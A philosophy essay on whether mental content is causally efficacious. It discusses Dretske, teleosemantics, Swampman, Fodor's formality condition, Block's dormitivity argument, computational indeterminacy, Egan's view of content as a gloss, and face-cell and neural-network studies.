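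The natural extension is that learning recruits N for a role it plays together with other states. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could do this, because what N should cause in each new case depends on the contents of all the states involved. This is a serious problem for Dretske, since the beliefs we use to explain what people do seldom have only one effect.

Physiologists can also explain how Mara's brain acquired its wiring. The relief she felt as a child presumably had a neural basis, which strengthened certain connections. If a physical explanation of her reaching today threatens to exclude content, so does a physical explanation of her learning. Distinguishing structuring from triggering causes therefore does not solve the exclusion problem, as Ludwig notes. If one of the replies to exclusion succeeded, the distinction would still help with the worry about extrinsic content.

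### Contents from natural selection

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau also explain content by history, but their approach, teleosemantics, gives natural selection a larger role. In Millikan's version, a state's content is the condition under which the behaviour it prompts does what selection favoured that behaviour for.

Shea illustrates this with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and how far and in what direction other bees then fly depends on the dance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, flights like this helped colonies survive because there was nectar at that spot. So the dance means that there is nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun.

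Papineau applied the idea to beliefs. Roughly, a belief's content is the condition under which the behaviour it prompts would satisfy the thinker's desires. Suppose Mara wants water and a belief prompts her to reach for a glass. Reaching for it will satisfy her desire if the glass holds water, so her belief is that the glass holds water.

Nobody inherits a belief about a particular glass, so teleosemanticists have to explain how learned states get functions. Millikan holds that some learned states derive their functions from the mechanism that produced them. For example, if babies have evolved a mechanism for recognizing the people around them, and a baby uses it to learn his father's face, the new state has the function of tracking his father. Shea doubts that this covers most human learning. If a mechanism evolved simply to find patterns in sounds, its function does not determine whether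 someone who learns a loon's song is tracking loons in general, one particular loon or a pattern of sound.

Dretske denied that selection among ancestors could give content the explanatory role that learning gives it. A bee that inherited its response to the dance did not acquire it because of anything its own states indicated. Godfrey-Smith argued that selection does fit Dretske's pattern of explanation, and Shea's theory covers both learning and selection. But Mara's own learning seems more relevant than her ancestors' survival to explaining why she in particular reaches for water.

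### Swampman

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a person. Philosophers call such a duplicate Swampman. A duplicate of Mara would have N and be in the same state of thirst, and her arm would go out to the glass. But she would have no ancestors and would never have learned anything, so according to both teleosemantics and Dretske's theory, her N would have no content. Many people find this hard to accept. Ludwig remarks that we would happily explain someone's behaviour by her reasons even if we were convinced that she had existed for only five minutes, especially if we were that person.

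N has a different content in Twin Mara and, if these theories are right, none in Swamp Mara, who still reaches. So N can move an arm without being about anything. This counts against the statement in *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022) that neural patterns have causal power "solely by virtue of what they mean" to the organism. It does not refute Dretske, who used content to explain how N came to be linked with reaching. Only chance explains that link in Swamp Mara, but this does not show that content plays no part in explaining it in ordinary cases.

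Millikan answers that Swampman does not belong to the same real kind as us. Human beings are a kind because of their shared descent, so what we know about them would apply to Swampman only by accident. Shea objects that Swampman would fall off a cliff just as we would, and for the same reason. Millikan therefore has to explain why generalizations about content depend on descent when generalizations about falling do not.

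Papineau treats teleosemantics as a discovery about what our ordinary idea of content picks out in the actual world, where there are no swamp creatures. He concedes that we could explain behaviour by properties that swamp creatures share with us, but thinks we would gain nothing by doing so. Shea thinks Papineau concedes too much, because the shared properties occur much more widely in nature and explain less.

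Shea's own answer uses two machines formed by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably lets them bounce off the edge of its hand. If success is whatever a system reliably does, then Misser fails whenever it happens to catch something, and if an accident turned Catcher into Misser, its misses would become successes. Shea thinks this account lacks any connection with benefit. Some outcomes count as successes because they have benefited the system, or because selection or learning has favoured them. Without such a history, there is no success or failure for content to explain, though a chance system that can learn will soon acquire one.

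Shea restricts this answer to simple systems and allows that a swamp human's conscious thoughts may have content from the start. That makes the answer easier to believe but leaves open whether Swamp Mara believes that her glass holds water.

### Is content a by-product of use?

Bernache Maldonado (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, raises a problem that does not depend on duplicates. Input theories say that a state gets its content from its causes, while output theories say that it gets its content from its effects, including its contribution to a system's successes. The argument against output theories is roughly this:

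1. A state acquires content by playing a certain causal role.
2. If a state has content because it plays that role, its content cannot explain why it plays the role.
3. So content does not explain the state's causal role, and is only a by-product of it.

Bernache Maldonado applies this to Shea's theory, on which an inner state has content only if it correlates with something outside the system and a process in the system uses that correlation to perform a task function. A task function is an outcome that the system produces reliably in varied conditions and that selection, learning or its contribution to survival has stabilized. So the process is already at work when the state acquires its content. Even if the state acquired content as soon as the process began, the content would still be a result of the process.

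This argument generalizes Ludwig's objection about timing, but it does not distinguish earlier from later uses of a state. The rat's training gives C its content, and the rat presses the bar again a week later. The training came before that press, so the order of events does not prevent the content from explaining it. Similarly, a baker's reputation comes from the bread she has sold and helps her sell more, but it works through what customers now remember. What remains of the rat's training is the wiring of its brain, which a swamp rat could have without the training. So the argument does not show that content comes too late, but those who think content explains behaviour still need to say what a state's history contributes beyond the traces it left.

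Bernache Maldonado also applies the argument to structural representations, which represent things by resembling them in structure, as maps do. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017, using Woodward's theory of causation, that this similarity is causally relevant to success. Suppose a traveller uses a map to find her hotel. If we redraw a street on the map, she gets lost. If we then move the real street to match, she finds the hotel again. Her success therefore depends on the match between the map and the town.

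Bernache Maldonado replies that parts that represent nothing can also match the world. For example, the length of Mara's legs suits the height of her stairs but does not represent it. If her legs were much shorter, she would stumble unless the stairs were lower too. A structural representation differs in that it is supposed to match its target, but Bernache Maldonado argues that no one has shown that this difference affects anything. That seems right, but the match itself helps to explain why Mara does not stumble. If a true belief is true partly because it matches the world, then truth might help to explain success in the same way.

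### What content adds to an explanation of success

On Shea's view, correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. One of his examples is a monkey that has learned to choose the bucket with more objects. A neuroscientist could trace each choice from the monkey's eyes to its arm without mentioning numbers. But the objects may look or sound different each time, and the monkey may have to reach in a different direction. In every case, activity in part of the monkey's brain correlates with the number of objects, and the monkey compares two such quantities and chooses the larger. This explains how it keeps getting the bucket with more objects.

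Shea compares watching a rat's limbs in isolation to watching a teenager's thumbs during a video game without seeing the screen. The thumb movements look arbitrary until we see what they do to the character in the game. But not every causal chain benefits from such an explanation. Saying that a rifle's firing pin represents the pull of a finger would only redescribe one link in a chain we already understood.

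Egan, who regards content as a gloss that theorists add, objects that the monkey's success can be explained by correlations alone. Shea answers that correlations may explain why the monkey reliably produces an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. Godfrey-Smith makes a related complaint about teleosemantics: explaining success by contents defined in terms of success is like saying that a pill causes sleep because it has the power to do so. Shea therefore also requires that, when the behaviour was stabilized, representations correlated with or otherwise corresponded to what they represent. Content then partly explains how the system succeeded.

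Shea does not apply his theory to beliefs, but this part of it fits Mara well. Her brain activity explains the path of her hand, but not why she ends up with a drink of water. If her brother had secretly filled the glass with vinegar, her hand could have taken the same path, but she would have drunk vinegar. She gets water because her belief is true, and whether it is true depends on its content. She might also have used her other hand, reached around a jug or asked her brother to pass the glass. These movements have little in common except that each is a way of getting what she believes is water.

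This makes content relevant to her success, but may not make it efficacious. Shea compares explanations by content to Jackson and Pettit's program explanations, and stays neutral on whether content itself causes anything. He notes that contents are partly historical and partly tied to the effects they are supposed to explain. He also notes that some steps from one representation to another exactly parallel steps between their vehicles. If Mara goes from believing that the glass holds water to intending to reach for it, her brain goes from N to another neural state, and Swamp Mara's brain would make the same transition.

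## Whether meaning matters in a system that computes by form

A pocket calculator adds 7 and 5 by passing through a series of electrical states. Its engineers arranged these states to parallel steps in arithmetic, so the last one stands for 12. But each state leads to the next because of its voltages, and the circuits would work the same way if the owner didn't know the display showed numbers. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo 2026) defines the theory in its title as the claim that the mind is a computing system. According to this theory, thinking works similarly. This would explain why Mara's thoughts follow one another sensibly, but it makes it hard to see what their meaning contributes.

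### Symbols and their shapes

Suppose Mara knows that a glass holds either water or vinegar. She sniffs it, decides it does not hold vinegar, and concludes that it holds water. Logicians can capture this inference in a rule that mentions only the form of sentences: given "A or B" and "not B", write "A". A machine can follow the rule by matching shapes, without any connection to water or vinegar. Yet whenever the two sentences it starts with are true, so is the one it writes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* credits Gottlob Frege with working out this way of stating deductive rules in 1879.

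Fodor thought that Mara's brain works like such a machine, with symbols in a language of thought instead of written sentences. In 1980 he called this the formality condition, which says that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations, those unrelated to what the representations stand for. Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, quotes his comparison of a symbol to a key, whose shape determines which locks it will open.

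Figdor points out that "form", or syntax, here covers both grammatical and physical properties. A symbol has grammatical properties, such as being a noun, because of how it combines with other symbols. Its physical properties include being a certain pattern of neural firing. Fodor needs both kinds, because the grammatical properties explain how thoughts combine and the physical ones explain how a thought can cause anything.

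Fodor's main argument for the computational theory of mind was that it explains how a physical thing can reason. Physical states can cause one another because of their form, and logic shows that steps based on form alone can preserve truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* reports the philosopher John Haugeland's slogan for this idea, that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. Researchers who model the mind with artificial neural networks, in which simple units pass numbers to one another, often deny that the brain contains sentence-like symbols, but most agree with Fodor that computation is insensitive to meaning.

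If the form of a system's symbols determines every step of its computation, their meaning seems to have no causal role. Fodor replied that formal processes implement psychological laws about content, so a desire for water still causes what we would expect a desire for water to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry about this reply with the shadow of a moving car. We can use the shadow's current position to predict its position a second later, but the earlier position does not cause the later one. Similarly, the contents of a person's thoughts might follow one another in an orderly way only because the symbols that carry them do, and not because one content causes the next.

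### Psychology without content

Stich concluded in 1983 that psychologists could drop content. Under his syntactic theory of the mind, they would state their laws in terms of the form of mental symbols and how the symbols interact. One law might be that people who have beliefs of the forms "A or B" and "not B" tend to acquire the belief "A". It would apply equally to Mara and Twin Mara, whose symbols are the same but have different contents. Stich asked what psychologists gain by mentioning content, though he did not deny that the symbols have it.

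Stephen Stich thought psychologists would sometimes do better to explain behavior without referring to the contents of mental states. His best-known example is Mrs. T, an old woman who was losing her memory. When asked what had happened to President McKinley, she would answer, "McKinley was assassinated", but she could not say whether he was dead. It is hard to say what she believed, since someone who does not know that assassination kills people hardly has the idea of it. A psychologist who describes mental states only by their syntax does not have to settle this. To predict what Mrs. T would say, it is enough to know that she had kept one symbol and lost many of those it used to interact with.

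Burge replies that the formal theory Stich compares with content hardly exists. Psychologists who study perception describe how the visual system gets from light on the retina to a representation of an object's size, shape or colour, and they identify each state by what it represents, not as a formal symbol. Stich's laws would also not explain why behaviour succeeds, which Shea explains in terms of content.

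These are good reasons for psychologists to keep the notion of content, but weaker reasons for thinking that content causes anything. Psychologists also need numbers to report reaction times, but the numbers do not cause the reactions.

Figdor argues that content could be efficacious even if Fodor is right about how computation works. The opposing argument is a computational version of the argument from duplicates, on which only a symbol's physical form, or something that supervenes on that form, can have effects. It depends on the assumption that the form is intrinsic, so that broad content cannot supervene on it. Figdor thinks we have no good scientific reason to assume this. Some theoretical chemists argue that a molecule has a definite structure only because it interacts with its surroundings, and nobody concludes that molecular structure has no effects. Neuroscientists also classify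 parts of the brain partly by what they do, as when they call one region the fusiform face area. Mara's state might therefore be the kind of neural state it is partly because of her surroundings.

This is a fair challenge to the assumption, but the molecule is interacting with its surroundings when it has its effects, whereas Mara's childhood interactions with water are over. Even if neuroscientists classified her state and Twin Mara's differently because of those interactions, the same signals would still reach both women's arms.

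### The sleeping pill

Block's "Can the Mind Change the World?" (1990) raises a difficulty that would remain even if content were entirely inside the head. He begins with three claims that each seem true but conflict: the content of a thought is relevant to what the thought causes, this content is the meaning of an internal representation, and the brain's processors respond to the form of representations, not to their meaning. Block argues that it does not help to say, as a functionalist may, that a symbol's meaning is just its causal role and therefore part of how the system works. His reason is that a property that consists in having certain effects does not seem to cause them.

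His example is dormitivity, the property of having some property or other that causes sleep. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a dormitive pill puts someone to sleep, one of its chemical properties is enough to do so.
2. If its dormitivity caused sleep too, everyone who ever fell asleep after taking such a pill would have done so from two sufficient causes.
3. It is not credible that sleep is always overdetermined in this way.
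4. So dormitivity does not cause sleep.
5. For a functionalist, believing that the glass holds water is likewise the property of being in some state that causes reaching, among other things.
6. So this property does not cause reaching.

Crane lists among the main sources of doubt about mental causation the general claim that functional properties have no effects and only the structures that realize them do. In his example, the spring and the bar of a mousetrap catch the mouse, and it is hard to see what being a mousetrap adds. Block allows that a functional property can affect someone who recognizes it. For example, a patient who reads "sleeping pill" on a label may doze off because of what she has read. But this exception does not cover N's effect on Mara's arm, because nothing in her arm recognizes N's functional properties.

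One reply is that Block wrongly infers from a statement's being empty that there is no cause. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is empty too, yet something did cause the fire. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that dormitive pills don't work because "dormitive pills cause sleep" is empty. But Block asks which of the pills' properties cause sleep, and the reply doesn't address that question.

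A more promising reply is that beliefs have much richer roles than sleeping pills. From "She reached because she thought it was water," we learn which of many possible beliefs she had, and we can predict that she would also use the liquid to revive a wilting plant. A functionalist can add that her belief alone does not guarantee a reach, since she also has to want a drink. The explanation is therefore informative, but the same question arises about each effect in the role. N also sends the signals when Mara waters the plant, and having a role with many parts does not seem to help N play any one of them.

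Kim replies that there is no second-order property to worry about. If dormitivity is having the property that causes sleep, and that property is a certain chemical one, then dormitivity is just the chemical property. Block objects that having the colour of the sky is not the same as being blue, although the sky is blue. If the sky were orange, a pumpkin would have the colour of the sky without being blue. Kim must therefore mean that we can use "dormitivity" as a name for whichever property causes sleep. A functionalist who says this about belief has adopted Lewis's view, on which N causes Mara's arm to move and the property she shares with a Martian does not.

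The remaining option is to reject the second or third step. *Is There a Problem with Mental Causation?* finds the same strategy in Block's argument as in Kim's exclusion argument, since both assume that two sufficient causes would be an unacceptable overdetermination. A good answer to Kim therefore works here too. For example, if dormitivity shares the chemical's power to cause sleep, the patient's sleep is not overdetermined. This seems to be the functionalist's best reply, but it depends on whether different realizers have a power in common, which is disputed.

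Block's argument does not apply to content that depends on history, because a property such as having learned from water is not defined by its effects. But this still leaves the earlier problem of how a fact about the past could make a difference beyond the traces it left.

### Meaningful symbols

Rescorla (2012), in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, takes up Block's worry and answers it with an interventionist theory of causal relevance. A standard example from the psychology of vision shows how this could work. The visual system estimates an object's size from the angle it takes up at the eye and an estimate of how far away it is. For small angles measured in radians,

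size ≈ angle × distance.

If the angle is 0.1 and the visual system represents the object as 2 metres away, it will represent the object as 0.2 metres wide. If an experimenter uses lenses to change the distance estimate to 4 metres but keeps the angle the same, the size estimate will double to 0.4 metres. So what the distance estimate represents makes a difference to what the size estimate represents.

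A defender of the formality condition will say that the experimenter also changed the form of the first state, and that the form made the difference. Rescorla answers by rejecting the view that computation manipulates purely formal symbols, whose meanings can be added or taken away. In *From Ockham to Turing*, he explores the alternative that many mental computations operate on symbols that are inherently representational. On this view, a mental symbol for a distance of 2 metres could not have meant 4 metres, just as a belief about water could not have been a belief about vinegar.

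Rescorla argues that the mathematics of computation allows symbols to be identified by what they represent. Alan Turing's abstract machines follow a table that specifies which symbol to write in which circumstances, but the table does not specify what makes two marks the same symbol. We can sort marks by shape or by what they represent, and the rules for writing them are equally mechanical either way. If mental symbols are sorted by what they represent, there is no separate formal symbol that could produce the effects in place of the meaningful one.

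The neurons still have to be accounted for. Woodward lets a mental state's realizer change along with the state, which is reasonable when the realizer guarantees the state. But N does not guarantee broad content, as Twin Mara shows. Rescorla's approach therefore supports the claim that it matters whether Mara represents the glass as holding water rather than vinegar, but it gives much less support to the claim that it matters whether she represents H2O rather than XYZ.

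### One gate, two computations

In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content* (2026), Harbecke and Shagrir accept that computation is insensitive to content, a premise Rescorla rejects, but deny that content is therefore causally irrelevant. Their argument draws on computational indeterminacy, the fact that one physical state can realize more than one formal structure.

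An electrical gate with two inputs and one output illustrates this. Each input can have a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To treat the gate as computing with 1s and 0s, we have to decide which voltages count as 1:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
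| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

In the third column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. In the last column, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. The voltages are the same in both cases.

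Suppose that a gate like this controls the arm of a robot. One input represents whether the robot needs water and the other whether there is water in front of it, and in both cases only a high voltage represents "yes". Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, suggests that contents like these would explain why we should interpret such a device as computing AND. The route from there to a causal role for content is roughly this:

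1. The gate's physical states realize both AND and OR.
2. What the states represent settles which of these the gate computes.
3. Which of these it computes is causally relevant to what the robot does.
4. So what the states represent is causally relevant to what the robot does, even though the gate responds only to voltages.

There are several alternatives to the second step. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan replies that the outside facts relevant to how the device reacts are ordinary causal facts, such as how a change in voltage at its sensors affects its behaviour, not facts about what represents what. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025) appeal to the device's function in its wider surroundings, which they think need not involve content. For example, the robot's gate might compute AND because its job is to start the arm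 only when both conditions hold. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir suggest that scientists can often single out one computation with the methods they use to choose between theories that fit the same data.

Even if content does settle which computation the gate performs, it does not follow without a further assumption that content helps to cause what the robot does. The date settles whether a storm is a June storm, and a June storm may flood a cellar, but the date does not help to flood it. When one of the robot's inputs is low and the other is high, the gate's output is middle. If the motor in the arm starts only at a high voltage, the arm stays down, whether we call the gate an AND gate or an OR gate. If we replaced the motor with one that starts at a middle voltage, the arm would move, whatever we called the gate.

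Harbecke and Shagrir could answer that we should describe the effect as well as the cause in computational terms. A middle output counts as 0 for an AND gate and as 1 for an OR gate, so content does make a difference to whether the output is a 1. But this resembles the attempt to save broad content by describing Mara's movement as a reach for water. Content makes a difference to what the output counts as, but the question was whether it makes a difference to the movement of an arm. Harbecke and Shagrir stay neutral about how higher-level causation is related to physical causation, so their argument still needs an account of that relation.

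### Is content only a gloss?

Egan thinks computational explanations do not need content. She imagines a mechanism called Visua that uses the difference between the images in the two eyes to compute how far away an object is. Twin Visua is physically identical, but belongs to a creature in such different surroundings that its states do not represent distance. According to Egan, both compute the same mathematical function. She thinks we can explain what each mechanism does by describing this function, the steps that compute it, and the ways the mechanism's states normally vary with its surroundings. Scientists also describe what the states represent because this helps readers see how the theory relates to vision.

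Critics reply that the mathematics is less fundamental than Egan supposes. If the visual system represents an object as 5 metres away, we can describe its estimate with the number 5 in metres or 16.4 in feet. Changing the units changes the number without changing how far away the object looks. The objection seems right about the particular numbers, though Egan could say that the relation between inputs and outputs is the same whatever units we use.

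In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) instead accepts Egan's standards and argues that content can meet them. Egan requires that scientists use content to distinguish the states they describe, so that a change in content would be a change in the system itself. She also requires a naturalistic relation between a state and its content, one that does not depend on what is convenient for scientists to say. The activity of a brain cell that responds to faces also varies with many other things, including face-like shapes and two dots above a curved line. If scientists choose faces as the content only because readers find this easiest to follow, the content is a gloss.

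### What face cells encode

Heemskerk's test case is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of cells in macaque brains. Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of human faces from an online database. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of features that vary most across a set. They kept 25 dimensions for shape, the first of which combined changes in hairline, face width and eye height. Another 25 dimensions described appearance, such as skin texture and colour, independently of shape.

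Each face was now a list of 50 numbers. Chang and Tsao generated new faces by choosing the numbers at random, showed them to the monkeys, and recorded how fast individual cells fired. They averaged the faces that made a cell fire to work out the cell's axis, a list of 50 weights for how strongly it responds to each dimension. On average, a cell responded to 6.1 dimensions.

They found that a cell's response to a face depends on the dot product of the face, f, and the cell's axis, a:

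a · f = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₅₀f₅₀.

With only two dimensions, one for shape and one for appearance, a face might be (3, 2). A cell with the axis (1, 0) would encode only the face's shape, as 3, and a cell with the axis (0, 1) only its appearance, as 2. Cells in the face-selective areas ML and MF mostly encoded shape, and cells in a third area, AM, mostly encoded appearance, though both kinds of cell occurred in ML/MF and in AM. Using about 200 cells, Chang and Tsao could very accurately reconstruct the faces the monkeys had seen.

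Heemskerk argues that the two kinds of cell compute the same function, a dot product, so Chang and Tsao must be distinguishing them by content. Egan can answer that taking a dot product with (1, 0) and taking one with (0, 1) are different functions, just as doubling and tripling a number are. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines which weights a cell has, and that the weights would not explain face recognition unless we knew what they measured. That is true, but Egan already allows the explanation to include facts about what the cells' activity varies with.

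His better argument is that there are too many such facts. Monkeys that see faces often see hands as well, so a face cell's activity varies with the presence of hands, which play no part in recognizing faces. Heemskerk narrows down the candidates by asking what the cells can pick up from the world and what the rest of the brain can recover from their firing, both of which depend on the monkey and not on the scientist's readers. By this standard, the cells represent certain precisely defined shapes, and saying that they represent faces is only a gloss. However, Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers could recover from the cells, and Heemskerk acknowledges that the hypothesis that the brain recovers the same information needs further testing.

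Researchers can test directly which internal states an artificial neural network uses, because they can change any of them and observe the result. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that judges whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. A simple algorithm for this task checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the results. To find out whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers copy the internal state that seems to record whether the second pair matches from one run into another, and see whether the answer changes as it would under the algorithm. It does, when they describe the network's activity in suitably rotated coordinates. The choice of mapping between algorithm and network matters, because if any mapping were allowed, however complicated, almost every sufficiently large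 network that does the task would count as using every algorithm for it. With a reasonable mapping, the interventions establish that a state carries information about whether the pair matches and that the network uses this information. They do not establish where content comes from, because Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already represent something. They also do not separate the effects of the content from those of the state that carries it, because a duplicate network whose inputs represented something else would respond to every intervention in the same way.

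### Explaining and producing

Heemskerk wants to show that content can figure in a causal explanation of how the brain works, and that a change in content would change the system. He imagines that all faces become flat and featureless but each makes its own sound, and that the cells that used to encode shape come to encode these sounds. The monkey then either can no longer recognize faces or has to do so in a different way. But the cells here respond to new inputs and have new weights, so their causal connections have changed along with their content. Twin Visua is a harder test because the content differs while the mechanism works exactly as before.

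A wide face in front of a monkey helps cause a shape cell to fire, but the width of that face is not the cell's content, because the cell can misrepresent. If an experimenter made the cell fire with an electrode while the monkey was looking at a narrow face, the cell would represent a width that was not there. The cells that receive its signals would respond just as they do when a wide face is present.

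Likewise, Mara reaches for the glass even if her brother has filled it with vinegar, and "she thought it was water" still explains why. It does so by connecting her present state with the circumstances in which she acquires and uses such beliefs. A neuroscientist who traced the signals to her arm would leave out that connection and still have a complete causal account of the movement.
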